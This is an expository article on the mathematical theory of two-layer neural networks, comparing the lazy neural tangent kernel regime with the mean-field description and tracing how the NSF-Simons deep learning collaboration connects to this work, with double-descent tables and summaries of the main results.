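# Mean-field and neural tangent kernel theory in the NSF-Simons Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning

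## The collaboration, the two-layer network and its two limits

The Collaboration on the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning was a five-year research programme in mathematics, statistics and computer science, funded jointly by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science. It aimed to explain mathematically why deep learning, the training of neural networks on large amounts of data, works as well as it does. One line of work connected with it concerns the two-layer network, about the simplest neural network that is more than a linear formula. Andrea Montanari of Stanford University, Song Mei and several coauthors have studied this network in two limits where they can calculate its errors. In one limit, the network's neurons stay almost exactly at their random starting positions during training. In the other, they move and come to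 respond to the patterns in the data that matter for prediction.

NSF announced two five-year awards of $10 million each under the same programme. One went to this collaboration, led by the University of California, Berkeley, and the other to THEORINET, a team based at Johns Hopkins University. In its call for proposals, NSF expected to contribute about $10 million to the two projects combined, with up to the same amount from the Simons Foundation. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the NSF award's budget period as 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2025.

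Peter Bartlett, a Berkeley professor of statistics and computer science, directed the collaboration. The Simons Foundation's *NSF-Simons Research Collaborations on the Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning* lists Montanari as one of seven principal investigators, with Emmanuel Abbé, Mikhail Belkin, Amit Daniely, Alexander Rakhlin, Nathan Srebro and Roman Vershynin. Bin Yu, Elchanan Mossel and Nike Sun were co-investigators. Bartlett explained the motive in a Berkeley press release, which BigDATAwire published as *UC Berkeley to Lead $10M NSF/Simons Foundation Project* (2020). He said that deep learning's recent successes came from craftsmanship and that much of the work "contradicts a lot of our classical understanding of statistical methodology".

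The research agenda rested on three hypotheses:

- Overparametrization, which means having more adjustable weights than training examples, allows efficient optimization.
- Interpolation, an exact fit to the training data with its noise included, is compatible with good predictions on new data, because the training algorithm favours some exact fits over others. Theorists call this preference implicit regularization.
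- Depth, the stacking of many layers, makes a network's representations richer, because later layers can build on what earlier ones compute.

The first two hypotheses conflict with textbook statistics, which advises keeping a model simple enough that its training error is a fair guide to its error on new data. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, conjecture that a trained network has two components: a simple one that does the predicting, and a spiky one that fits the noise and does little harm away from the training points. The results they survey support this in specific, mostly linear settings. They also note that none of these results gives evidence that depth helps optimization or generalization. Two-layer theory is therefore relevant to the first two hypotheses but has little bearing on the third.

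Much of the theory is older than the grant, and the collaboration built on three papers it did not fund. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, described the mean-field picture, in which the neurons move. The term "lazy training", for the picture in which they stay put, comes from *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), by Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach, none of whom was an investigator in the collaboration. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, derived the lazy picture as a special limit of the mean-field one.

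Later papers do acknowledge the collaboration's grants, including *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) and *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025). Song Mei is not on the published list of investigators, but has a documented link to the collaboration through Montanari and joint papers. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Song Mei* page records a Stanford doctorate in 2020 with Montanari as adviser. In 2021 Mei, by then in Berkeley's statistics department, coauthored two papers that acknowledge the collaboration's support, *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) and *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021). The latter calculates how much less data a model needs when its design builds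 in a symmetry, such as the fact that shifting an image does not change what it shows.

### Learning from examples

All of this work concerns supervised learning. A data set holds n examples, each a pair (x_i, y_i). The input x_i is a list of d numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the label y_i is the number to predict from it. The pairs come independently from a single probability distribution, which the learner does not know. The learner chooses a function f, and the square loss (y − f(x))² measures how badly f misses on one example. Its average over the training examples is the training error, and its expected value on a fresh example is the test error:

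training error = (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))²

test error = E[(y_new − f(x_new))²]

The generalization error is the test error minus the training error. If each label is a signal plus independent noise of variance τ², no function can bring the test error below τ². A model that interpolates has zero training error, so its generalization error on noisy data is at least τ². The second hypothesis must therefore mean that the test error of an interpolating model can come close to τ², not that its generalization error can vanish.

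Gradient descent is the standard way to choose f. It starts from random weights, finds the direction in which the training error falls most steeply, takes a small step that way and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a single example, or a small batch, at each step. With θ for all the weights together and s for the step size, the update on example k is

θ ← θ + 2s (y_k − f(x_k)) ∇f(x_k),

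where ∇f(x_k) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. The size of the miss multiplies the step, so an example that the network already predicts exactly changes nothing. Theorists often let the step size shrink towards zero, which turns the sequence of steps into a smooth path called gradient flow.

In one-pass training, every step uses a new example, so each step is, on average, a step down the test error, and under weak assumptions the generalization error vanishes. Mei and colleagues assumed one pass throughout their 2018 paper and defended this as close to practice in large applications, where training visits each example a few times at most. With repeated passes over the same data, known as epochs, the weights can adapt to the noise in particular labels, and training and test error can separate. Montanari and Urbani note that several epochs are nevertheless beneficial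 in most applications. A one-pass theory therefore does not cover overfitting, which is half of what the interpolation hypothesis is about.

### The two-layer network

The network itself is

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_i a_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩),

where the sum runs over m neurons. Neuron i forms a weighted sum of the d input numbers, ⟨w_i, x⟩, using its first-layer weights w_i. It passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The second-layer weight a_i multiplies the outcome, and the network averages over the neurons. The number of neurons m is the width. With d = 100 and m = 10,000 there are m(d + 1) = 1,010,000 weights to train.

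If σ were linear, the expression would be a linear function of x. Because σ is nonlinear, the training error is a non-convex function of the weights, and gradient descent could in principle get stuck far from the best fit. In practice it usually does not, and the overparametrization hypothesis is a proposed explanation.

A simple way to avoid the non-convexity is to leave the first layer at its random values and train only the second. In this random-features model, each σ(⟨w_i, x⟩) is a fixed feature of the input and the prediction is linear in the a_i, so fitting them is ordinary least squares. However, the features do not depend on the task. Suppose the label depends on x only through one direction u, as in a single-index model. In d = 100 dimensions, a random w_i of length one typically has an overlap of about 1/√d = 0.1 with u, so each neuron responds mostly to directions that are irrelevant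 to the label. Training the first layer as well allows feature learning, because the w_i can turn towards u.

Two-layer networks are far smaller than the systems in commercial use. Montanari and Urbani study them because fully connected networks of this kind are a component of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and because they already show several of the phenomena that puzzle theorists in larger systems.

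### Two sizes of second-layer weight

The effect of dividing by m in the formula depends on how large the a_i are when training starts. If they are of order one, so their size does not grow with the width, the network approaches the mean-field limit as the width grows, in which a differential equation governs the distribution of neuron weights. If they are of order √m, training starts in the lazy regime. The weights barely move, the network stays close to its first-order Taylor expansion around the random initial weights, and a fixed similarity function between inputs, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), determines what it learns.

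The square root comes from the random start. Before training, the m terms of the sum have random signs and largely cancel, so the sum is of order √m times the size of the a_i, and the output is that size divided by √m. Take m = 10,000, so that √m = 100. With a_i of size 1 the untrained output is about 0.01, practically zero. With a_i of size 100 it is about 1, comparable to a typical label. (Many papers write 1/√m in front of the sum and keep the a_i of order one, which is the lazy network in other notation.)

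Suppose training shifts every neuron's input ⟨w_i, x⟩ by 0.01, up or down depending on the sign of a_i, so that every term in the sum changes in the desired direction. If the slope of σ is near one, each term changes by about 0.01|a_i|, and so does the output, which is the average of the terms. The output therefore changes by about 1 when |a_i| = 100, but by only about 0.01 when |a_i| = 1. In the second case, every neuron's input would have to shift by about 1 to change the output by 1.

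A lazy network can fit data without moving its weights far, while a mean-field network has to rearrange its neurons. In Montanari and Urbani's model, each w_i has length one and the coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussian variables, so a typical neuron input has size one. Suppose the target is the linear function ⟨u, x⟩, with u of length one. The lazy network can fit it by adding 0.01u to each w_i with a_i = +100 and subtracting 0.01u from each w_i with a_i = −100. As long as the slope of σ stays near one, this changes the output by ⟨u, x⟩, the whole target, while moving each w_i by only 1% of its length. If the second derivative of σ is also near one, the curvature adds an error of only about 0.005. In the mean-field network, where a_i = 1, the same method requires adding all of u, which is as long as w_i itself, and the curvature error rises to about 0.5.

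The second layer behaves in the same way. Changing every a_i by about 1 in a helpful direction changes the output by about 1. That change in a_i is about 1% of a weight of size 100, but about 100% of a weight of size 1.

The arithmetic assumes that a single small change to the weights helps on all n training examples at once. Each example imposes an equation on the weights. When the weights greatly outnumber the examples, there are many exact solutions, and the hope is that one of them lies close to the random start. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe this as essentially a conjecture for networks in general, and as much better understood in the linear regime. Width thus sets the scale of the a_i and also supplies enough weights to satisfy the equations.

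Other differentiable models can also train lazily. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* shows that multiplying a general differentiable model's output by a large constant keeps its training close to that of the linearized model. Mei and colleagues observed in 2019 that, for the two-layer network, this multiplication amounts to starting with second-layer weights that are larger by the same factor. They also noted that, with a suitable initial scaling, lazy behaviour appears early in a run and mean-field behaviour later. The initial size of the a_i, which the person setting up the network chooses, therefore determines which description applies first but not which applies throughout the run. Bartlett and colleagues call the smaller, mean-field initialization "perhaps more realistic", even though most of their survey concerns the linear regime.

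On one view, fixed random features, given enough neurons and gradient-based training, are enough to explain how trained networks fit noisy data and still predict well. On the other, learned features are essential to that success, and a theory in which the first layer barely moves leaves out the main thing to be explained. Montanari and Mei have each worked on both the mean-field and NTK descriptions, so the disagreement is more about explanations than between groups of researchers. It was still unresolved when the funding period ended. At the Simons Foundation's 2025 Mathematical and Scientific Foundations of Deep Learning Annual Meeting, Srebro presented results on random-features networks, while Rong Ge of THEORINET described a simple model whose training passes from feature learning into an NTK phase in which it memorizes noise.

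## The case for treating wide networks as linear models

The linear view rests on a Taylor expansion. Write a_i and w_i for the random starting weights, and Δa_i and Δw_i for the changes that training makes to them. As long as the changes are small, the output of the two-layer network is close to

f(x) ≈ f_0(x) + (1/m) Σ_i Δa_i σ(⟨w_i, x⟩) + (1/m) Σ_i a_i ⟨Δw_i, x⟩ σ′(⟨w_i, x⟩),

where f_0 is the untrained network and σ′ is the slope of the activation. The sum over the Δa_i is the random-features model, with m adjustable numbers. The sum over the Δw_i is the neural tangent model. Each Δw_i has d coordinates, so this part has md adjustable numbers, and in high dimension it makes up nearly all of the expansion. Both sums are nonlinear in the input x but linear in the changes, so least squares can fit them together.

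The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction on another. If every a_i starts at ±√m, the first-layer part of the kernel is ⟨x, x′⟩ times the average over neurons of σ′(⟨w_i, x⟩)σ′(⟨w_i, x′⟩). For the ReLU, whose slope is zero or one, that average is the share of neurons active on both inputs. In a wide network, this share settles at its expected value, so the kernel no longer depends on the random draw of initial weights.

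### Why training reaches zero error

The training error of the linearized network is ‖y − f_0 − Φb‖²/n, where y lists the n training labels, f_0 lists the untrained network's predictions, and b lists the changes in the weights. The matrix Φ contains the gradients of those predictions, with one row per example and one column per weight. The error is a convex function of b, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. If the rows of Φ are linearly independent, some b fits every label exactly, and gradient flow converges exponentially fast to the exact fit closest to the starting weights.

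The real network follows the same path if Φ hardly changes along the way. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a sufficient condition for an exact fit near the start:

L ≤ 1 / (4 ‖Φ⁺‖ ‖Φ⁺(y − f_0)‖).

Here L bounds how fast Φ changes per unit of weight movement, Φ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Φ, and the last factor is the distance that the linearized weights travel. The gradients must therefore be nearly constant over that distance. Several proofs show that, under conditions of this type, the trained network and its linearization also make nearly the same predictions on new inputs.

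To fit arbitrary labels on n examples with d-dimensional inputs, a random-features model with m neurons needs m ≥ n, and the neural tangent model needs md ≥ n. In *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Zhong (2020) proved that the second condition is almost sufficient when inputs are uniform on a sphere. The neural tangent model can then fit any labels with high probability once md/(log md)^C ≥ n, where C is a constant. In their simulations with d = 20, the training error vanished sharply as md passed n, which suggests that the logarithm is a by-product of the proof. Based on parameter counts alone, with d = 500 and n = 4,000, the threshold would be 8 neurons for the neural tangent model and 4,000 for random features.

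This threshold applies to the linear model. Proofs that a nonlinear network stays close to its linearization have required greater widths, although Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) note in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that successive papers had steadily lowered the required width.

### Double descent in linear regression

Zero training error does not determine how well a model predicts new data. Textbooks describe a U-shaped curve, in which test error first falls as a model gains parameters and then rises as it starts to fit noise. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues observed that the test error of many models falls again once they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly, and named this pattern double descent.

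Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, found it in ordinary linear regression. Let y = ⟨β, x⟩ + noise, where the d coordinates of x are independent with variance one and the noise has variance τ². When d exceeds n, many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly, and the method takes the shortest, which is also where gradient descent from zero ends up. For large d and n with a fixed ratio, the test error is

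- τ² + τ² d/(n − d) for d < n;
- τ² + ‖β‖²(1 − n/d) + τ² n/(d − n) for d > n.

The more general bias and variance formulas of Misiakiewicz and Montanari reduce to the same expressions when the input covariance is the identity. With ‖β‖² = 4 and τ² = 1 they give:

| d/n | Error from missed signal (bias) | Error from fitted noise (variance) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
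| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10.00 | 11.36 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 3.20 | 0.25 | 4.45 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 4.71 |

Near d = n, essentially one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, and they must be huge to reproduce the noise. As d grows past n, the method can spread the same correction over more coefficients, which reduces the solution's norm and its variance. But the bias grows, because n examples span only n of the d directions and the method recovers only a fraction n/d of β.

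The error does fall again to the right of the peak, but only to 4.00, compared with 1.11 at the top of the table and 5 for a model that always predicts zero. Hastie and colleagues prove that in this setting the global minimum always lies at d < n, and that ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty on the squared length of the coefficients always beats interpolation. They find that extra parameters do help when the regression omits relevant inputs or when the data have a few dominant directions. The plain example cannot show this benefit because d is both the number of parameters and the dimension of the problem, so adding a parameter also adds an input and spreads the signal more thinly.

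### Random features: when more neurons help

The width of a two-layer network can grow while the data stay the same. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2020) calculated the test error of the random-features model as the width m, sample size n and input dimension d grow together with m/d and n/d fixed. The inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, and the target is a linear function, possibly with a random nonlinear part. The second-layer weights minimize the training error plus a ridge penalty λ.

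Their formula is explicit but long. For a ReLU network with n = 3d, a linear target, the same signal and noise as before and λ tending to zero, it gives:

| m/n | Bias | Variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.53 | 0.11 | 4.64 |
| 0.3 | 2.77 | 0.43 | 4.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.48 | 1.00 | 4.48 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 5.91 | 10.32 | 17.23 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 3.01 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 1.83 |
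| 10 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 1.61 |
| far larger | 0.11 | 0.32 | 1.43 |

The bias now has its own peak at m = n, so double descent occurs even when the labels contain no noise. Mei and Montanari prove that without a penalty, both bias and variance strictly decrease in m once m exceeds n. In the cases they plotted with a fixed positive penalty, the test error was also lowest at the largest widths. A penalty lowers the peak in test error, because double descent results from too little regularization. With the best penalty at each width, the peak disappears and the test error falls steadily from the narrowest network to the widest.

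The best penalty λ for a very wide network depends on the noise. It is positive at low signal-to-noise ratios and zero above a critical ratio, where the optimal model within this family practically interpolates the noisy labels. No penalty is needed there because the activation σ supplies one of its own. For a standard Gaussian input G, σ(G) is the sum of a constant, a linear part of size μ_1 = E[Gσ(G)] and a nonlinear remainder of variance μ_*². In the wide limit, the remainder acts like an extra ridge penalty. The critical ratio in the paper simplifies to μ_1²/μ_*², which is about 2.75 for the ReLU. The signal-to-noise ratio in the table is 4, so the built-in penalty is already larger than the noise requires, and adding to it would make the model worse.

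In this limit the model learns only the linear part of the target, and any nonlinear part adds to the noise. The 1.43 in the last row is the error of ridge regression on the d raw inputs. Ordinary least squares on those inputs would score 1.50, by the formula for linear regression with d/n = 1/3. Extra neurons therefore remove the added error that a narrow random first layer causes, but the final error is roughly that of classical linear regression. The result shows that massive overparametrization can be harmless, and even optimal for a given architecture, but it gives no example of a wide network learning something that a simple method misses.

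These results are limits, but they describe modest sizes well. In simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, Mei and Montanari found errors close to the predicted curve for a noisy linear target and two noiseless nonlinear ones. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (Kim, 2026) derives the finite-width correction for a fixed training set and a positive penalty. The leading term shrinks like 1/m. For the test error, this term depends on how random fluctuations in the similarities among training inputs correlate with fluctuations in the similarities between training and test inputs. When Kim left out these correlations, the formula still predicted the training error correctly but not the test error. The expansion loses accuracy when the penalty is small relative to the fluctuations, so it does not cover the peak at m = n, where a finite-width formula would be most useful.

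### The neural tangent model and harmless interpolation

For the neural tangent model, the counterpart of the peak at m = n lies at md = n. Montanari and Zhong proved that once md exceeds n by the logarithmic factor given above, the test error is close to that of an infinitely wide network. It is also close to that of a more familiar method, ridge regression on polynomials of the inputs. When n is well below d², the polynomials are linear and the equivalent penalty is

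(λ + Var σ′(G)) / (E σ′(G))²,

which for the ReLU equals 4λ + 1. Even with λ = 0, when the network fits every label exactly, the equivalent linear regression has a penalty of 1 and does not interpolate.

In one experiment they fitted a linear target with d = 500 and n = 4,000, varied the width from 10 to 1,000 neurons, and found that the errors of the two methods matched closely. Results from an actual two-layer network, trained from a suitable initialization on the same kind of target, also agreed.

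Misiakiewicz and Montanari use the kernel matrix, the n × n table of similarities between training inputs, to explain how a model can interpolate and still behave like one that does not. On the sphere, the kernel is a sum of terms that behave roughly like powers of the overlap ⟨x, x′⟩/d. An input's overlap with itself is 1, while two independent inputs in d = 100 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.1, whose square is 0.01 and cube 0.001. In the high-power terms, the off-diagonal entries are therefore small, and their combined effect is negligible as long as n is not too large. The high-degree part of the matrix is then close to a constant γ times the identity, so it acts like a ridge penalty, which also adds a multiple of the identity to the kernel matrix.

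The fitted function is therefore the sum of a smooth polynomial, which the hidden penalty γ regularizes against noise, and a narrow spike at each training input. The polynomial provides the predictions, and each spike makes up the difference between the polynomial and the training label. A new input overlaps only slightly with each training input and almost never lands on a spike, so the spikes add very little to the test error. This division into a simple and a spiky component has been proved in this setting, and Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that it holds for trained networks generally.

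The argument depends on high dimension, and interpolation is not always harmless. For linear regression with unequal input variances, Misiakiewicz and Montanari derive sufficient conditions for the error to approach τ² while the model interpolates noisy labels. The conditions require the signal to lie mainly in the high-variance directions, and they require effectively far more than n low-variance directions to absorb the noise. The noise condition is hard for real data to meet, because it fails if the k-th largest variance decays like k^−α for some α > 1, though it holds for the much slower decay k^−1(log k)^−β with β > 1.

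A practitioner can also stop training before the network has fitted the noise. Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, give a stopping rule that applies to general kernels and does not assume spherical inputs. It halts gradient descent when smoothed residuals fall to the level expected from noise alone. It also selects the number of random features or, for a network in the lazy regime, the width. They prove that the error then shrinks with n at the best possible worst-case rate, without advance knowledge of how smooth the target is. This brings the linear theory closer to practical use on real data, though it does so by avoiding interpolation.

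### What a linearized network cannot fit

The equivalence with polynomial regression also limits what these models can learn. Ghorbani and colleagues studied how well the random-features and neural tangent models can do with unlimited data when inputs are uniform on a sphere. If the number of neurons m lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), where d is the input dimension, and is not too close to either end, the random-features model fits only the best polynomial approximation of degree ℓ. The neural tangent model reaches degree ℓ + 1. Its advantage comes entirely from having d parameters per neuron, since the two models have the same limit when they have the same number of parameters.

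Unlimited width does not lift the ceiling, because the number of samples then imposes it. With n between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), no method based on a rotation-invariant kernel can fit more than the degree-ℓ part of the target. Kernel ridge regression attains this limit, even with a vanishing penalty. For d = 100 the highest degrees are:

| Size of n or m | Any such kernel method, n samples | Random features, m neurons | Neural tangent model, m neurons |
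|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 million to 100 million | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The boundaries are orders of magnitude and reflect the number of independent polynomials, which is about d^ℓ/ℓ! at degree ℓ. For d = 100, there are about 5,000 quadratic and 170,000 cubic ones. A method that treats all directions alike does not favor any of these polynomials, so it needs enough data or parameters to determine them all. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe the resulting test error as a staircase in n, where each drop corresponds to learning one more polynomial degree and can come with another double-descent peak.

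Simple experiments reproduce these failures. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted random features to a quadratic, the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half, in dimensions from 20 to 100. The fits did no better than a constant prediction. The neural tangent model learned this quadratic, and its error fell towards zero as n grew, but it also failed to beat a constant on the cubic Σ_i (x_i³ − 3x_i) in 30 and 50 dimensions. Montanari and Zhong saw a milder failure with d = 20, using a target with a fifth of its variance in a degree-four term. The test error did not approach zero even when n was around d².

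The same sample counts apply to fully connected networks of any depth in the lazy regime, because starting from independent Gaussian weights gives them a rotation-invariant kernel. The function x_1³ − 3x_1 depends on a single coordinate, yet in 100 dimensions such a network needs on the order of a million examples to beat a constant prediction. The difficulty comes from the random directions of the first-layer weights. Ghorbani and colleagues used their knowledge of the cubic target to place those weights along the coordinate axes. When they again fitted only the second layer by least squares, the error fell well below that of the constant prediction.

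## The case for the mean-field description

In the mean-field description, gradient descent moves the first-layer weights, so nobody has to set them by hand. Mei and colleagues derived this description in 2018 for one-pass SGD.

### From a list of neurons to a distribution

Write θ_i = (a_i, w_i) for all the weights of neuron i. Expanding the square in the test error gives

test error = E[y²] + (2/m) Σ_i V(θ_i) + (1/m²) Σ_i Σ_j U(θ_i, θ_j),

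with the two potentials

V(θ) = −E[y a σ(⟨w, x⟩)] and U(θ, θ′) = E[a σ(⟨w, x⟩) a′ σ(⟨w′, x⟩)].

V is low for a neuron whose output correlates with the label. U is high for two neurons whose outputs agree, so it penalizes redundancy. Both are averages over the data and don't depend on the width.

Renumbering the neurons changes nothing in this expression. All that matters is the share of neurons in each region of weight space, which is the distribution ρ:

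R(ρ) = E[y²] + 2 ∫ V(θ) ρ(dθ) + ∫∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ) ρ(dθ′).

The best network with m neurons has a loss within K/m of the loss of the best ρ, for a constant K. This is because, if we draw m neurons at random from the best ρ, the double sum differs on average from the double integral only in the m terms, out of m², that pair a neuron with itself.

On average, a small SGD step moves neuron i downhill on the function

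Ψ(θ; ρ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρ(dθ′).

All neurons share this landscape, and it shifts as they move, because it depends on ρ. Neurons do not appear, vanish or jump, so the density in a small region changes only through the flow across its boundary. The same accounting holds for a fluid that conserves mass. It gives the mean-field equation

∂_t ρ_t = 2 ∇·(ρ_t ∇Ψ(θ; ρ_t)),

where ∇· is the divergence and t is the number of steps times the step size. The test error R(ρ_t) never increases along this flow.

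Mei and colleagues proved that SGD follows the equation over any fixed training time if the activation is bounded, V and U are smooth, the width is much larger than d and the step size is much smaller than 1/d. Because the equation does not depend on the width, adding neurons to a network that is already this wide leaves the learning curve essentially unchanged. If the flow gets near an optimum in a time that does not grow with d, SGD needs a number of samples proportional to d, whatever the width.

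Three other groups arrived at closely related limits in 2018: Grant Rotskoff and Eric Vanden-Eijnden, Justin Sirignano and Konstantinos Spiliopoulos, and Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach. Mei and colleagues say those results appeared after the first version of their own preprint.

### Why a convex error does not guarantee success

R(ρ) is convex in ρ. Mixing two distributions half and half averages the outputs of the two networks, and the squared error of an average is at most the average of the squared errors. Unlike with the linearized network, however, this convexity does not by itself guarantee that training succeeds.

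But the straight path from ρ to a better distribution removes neurons in one place and creates them in another, while gradient descent has to move them continuously between the two. The flow stops as soon as Ψ is flat at every point where neurons sit, whereas a global optimum requires every neuron to sit at a global minimum of Ψ. A cluster of neurons at a local minimum that isn't global therefore satisfies the stopping condition and can still be far from the optimum.

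Noise removes these traps. Suppose each step also adds a little Gaussian noise to every weight and shrinks the weights slightly towards zero. The equation then gains a diffusion term, as in the heat equation, which spreads some density everywhere and lets neurons escape any valley. Mei and colleagues proved that the noisy flow has a single stationary density and converges to it from essentially any smooth starting density. The stationary density is proportional to exp(−βΨ), where 1/β is the strength of the noise and Ψ now includes the shrinkage penalty.

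The proof suggests that the guaranteed convergence can take time exponential in d. Noise adds an error of order d/β, so 1/β must be at most of order 1/d, and neurons escape slowly when the noise is that weak.

Chizat and Bach proved a guarantee that requires no noise. It applies to activations such as the ReLU, for which multiplying a neuron's weights by a positive factor multiplies its output by a fixed power of that factor. If the initial distribution covers the whole weight space, any limit the flow reaches is a global minimum. But Mei and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that this theorem does not establish how wide a finite network must be to follow the flow.

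### Two Gaussians with the same mean

Mei and colleagues tested the equation on a problem that no linear classifier can solve. Half of the inputs have label +1 and come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 + Δ in every coordinate. The other half have label −1 and come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 − Δ. Both classes are centred at zero, so only the length of the input vector separates them. In d = 40 dimensions with Δ = 0.8, typical lengths are about 11.4 for label +1 and 1.3 for label −1.

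The network had 800 neurons, second-layer weights fixed at one, and an activation that rises linearly between two flat sections. Because the data look the same in every direction, a rotationally symmetric ρ stays symmetric, and the equation reduces to one for the distribution of the lengths of the w_i. Mei and colleagues solved this one-dimensional equation numerically, and the solution closely matched the histograms of lengths from SGD runs. A separate minimization of R(ρ) predicted the final test error well over a range of Δ. They also proved that, for large d, SGD comes close to the best achievable error with a number of samples proportional to d.

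In the next experiment, the classes differed only within an unknown subspace, which the network had to find. With d = 320, a 60-dimensional subspace and 800 ReLU neurons, SGD reached a very small error after long stretches where the error stayed flat. The mean-field equation reproduced both the flat stretches and the drops.

The equation also predicts cases in which training fails. Mei and colleagues returned to the symmetric problem with d = 320 and Δ = 0.5, and replaced the activation with one that dips before it rises. They ran SGD from two random starts that differed only in the scale of the initial weights. One run reached a low error, and the other got stuck at a high one. The one-dimensional equation tracked both. A proof of convergence alone could not have distinguished the two starts, and the agreement is strong evidence that the limit captures the actual dynamics in these examples.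 However, the data are artificial, and Mei and colleagues chose them because the symmetry makes the equation solvable.

### Smaller widths, and the lazy regime as a limit

The 2018 theorem needs more neurons than input dimensions, even for very smooth targets. Classical approximation theory does not have this requirement, since the number of neurons it needs depends on the smoothness of the target and not directly on d. In 2019 Mei and colleagues closed most of this gap. With the second layer fixed, their bound on the difference between the test error of SGD and R(ρ_t), up to time T, is roughly

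K e^(KT) [ √(log m / m) + √(s (d + log m)) ],

where s is the step size and K depends on the regularity of the data and the activation. The dimension now appears only beside the step size, which must still be much smaller than 1/d. In the subspace version of the two-Gaussians problem, the required width fell from a multiple of d to a constant. A similar bound holds when the second layer trains too, with T³ in the exponent. For noisy SGD with a trained second layer, the bound still depends on the dimension.

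The same paper derives lazy training from the mean-field equation. Let r_t(x) be the target minus the prediction at time t. Then

∂_t r_t(x) = −E_x′[H_ρ(x, x′) r_t(x′)],

where H_ρ(x, x′) is the inner product of a neuron's gradients at x and x′, averaged over ρ_t. This is the neural tangent kernel, computed from the current neurons instead of the initial ones. A mean-field network therefore behaves at each moment like a kernel method, but the kernel changes as the neurons move.

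Making the initial second-layer weights α times larger slows the movement of ρ_t, the distribution of neuron parameters. If time is rescaled to keep the speed of learning comparable, ρ_t moves at a rate of order 1/α, and the kernel freezes at its initial value as α grows. Mei and colleagues bound the gap between the true and the frozen dynamics by a constant times d^(3/2) t²/α. A larger α thus prolongs the lazy phase, but the bound no longer guarantees that the two dynamics stay close once t² d^(3/2) exceeds α. The mean-field equation contains the lazy regime as a limit, while a linearized network cannot reproduce the motion of the neurons, which is a good argument for treating the mean-field equation as the more general description.

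### Learning in stages

The flat stretches in the ReLU experiment are common in practice, where training error often barely moves for a long time and then drops. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, studied them for a single-index target φ(⟨u, x⟩) with Gaussian inputs. They keep every w_i at length one. By symmetry, a wide network in high dimension then needs only two numbers per neuron, a_i and the overlap q_i = ⟨w_i, u⟩, and

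test error = Σ_k (φ_k − σ_k (1/m) Σ_i a_i q_i^k)².

Here φ_k and σ_k are the degree-k coefficients in the Hermite expansions of the target and the activation. Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated when the input is Gaussian.

At a random start, all the overlaps q_i are close to zero. The constant term (k = 0) does not involve them, so the a_i can fit it immediately. The linear term pushes each q_i even when q_i = 0, but the force from the quadratic term is proportional to q_i, and the force from the cubic term is proportional to q_i². Each degree can therefore be learned only after lower degrees have built up some overlap.

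The stages separate cleanly when the second layer trains much faster than the first, by a factor 1/ε. Leaving out constants, the predicted times are:

| Part of the target | Time of the drop | Length of the drop | Both for ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | ε | ε | 0.000001, 0.000001 |
| Linear | ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | ε^(1/2) | 0.014, 0.001 |
| Quadratic | ε^(1/4) | ε^(1/3) | 0.032, 0.010 |
| Cubic | ε^(1/6) | ε^(1/4) | 0.10, 0.032 |

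No entry depends on d. Where this order holds, Berthier and colleagues prove that one-pass SGD reaches a given test error with a number of samples proportional to d and a number of neurons that does not grow with d. A lazy network needs on the order of d^ℓ samples to learn a component of degree ℓ.

It is still a conjecture that the order holds in general. The derivation of the constant and linear stages uses matched asymptotic expansions, a standard but non-rigorous technique. For higher degrees, there is a theorem for a simplified model whose activation is a single Hermite polynomial. In simulations with ten ReLU neurons and a quadratic target, the three parts appeared in the predicted order. Berthier and colleagues could not check higher degrees, because the times are close together on a logarithmic scale and separating them would take a far smaller ε than was practical to simulate.

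This order has known exceptions. If the activation has no degree-k part, the network never learns the target's degree-k part. The order can also fail when the target lacks a low-degree part. For example, ⟨u, x⟩² has no linear part, so overlaps that start at exactly zero stay there.

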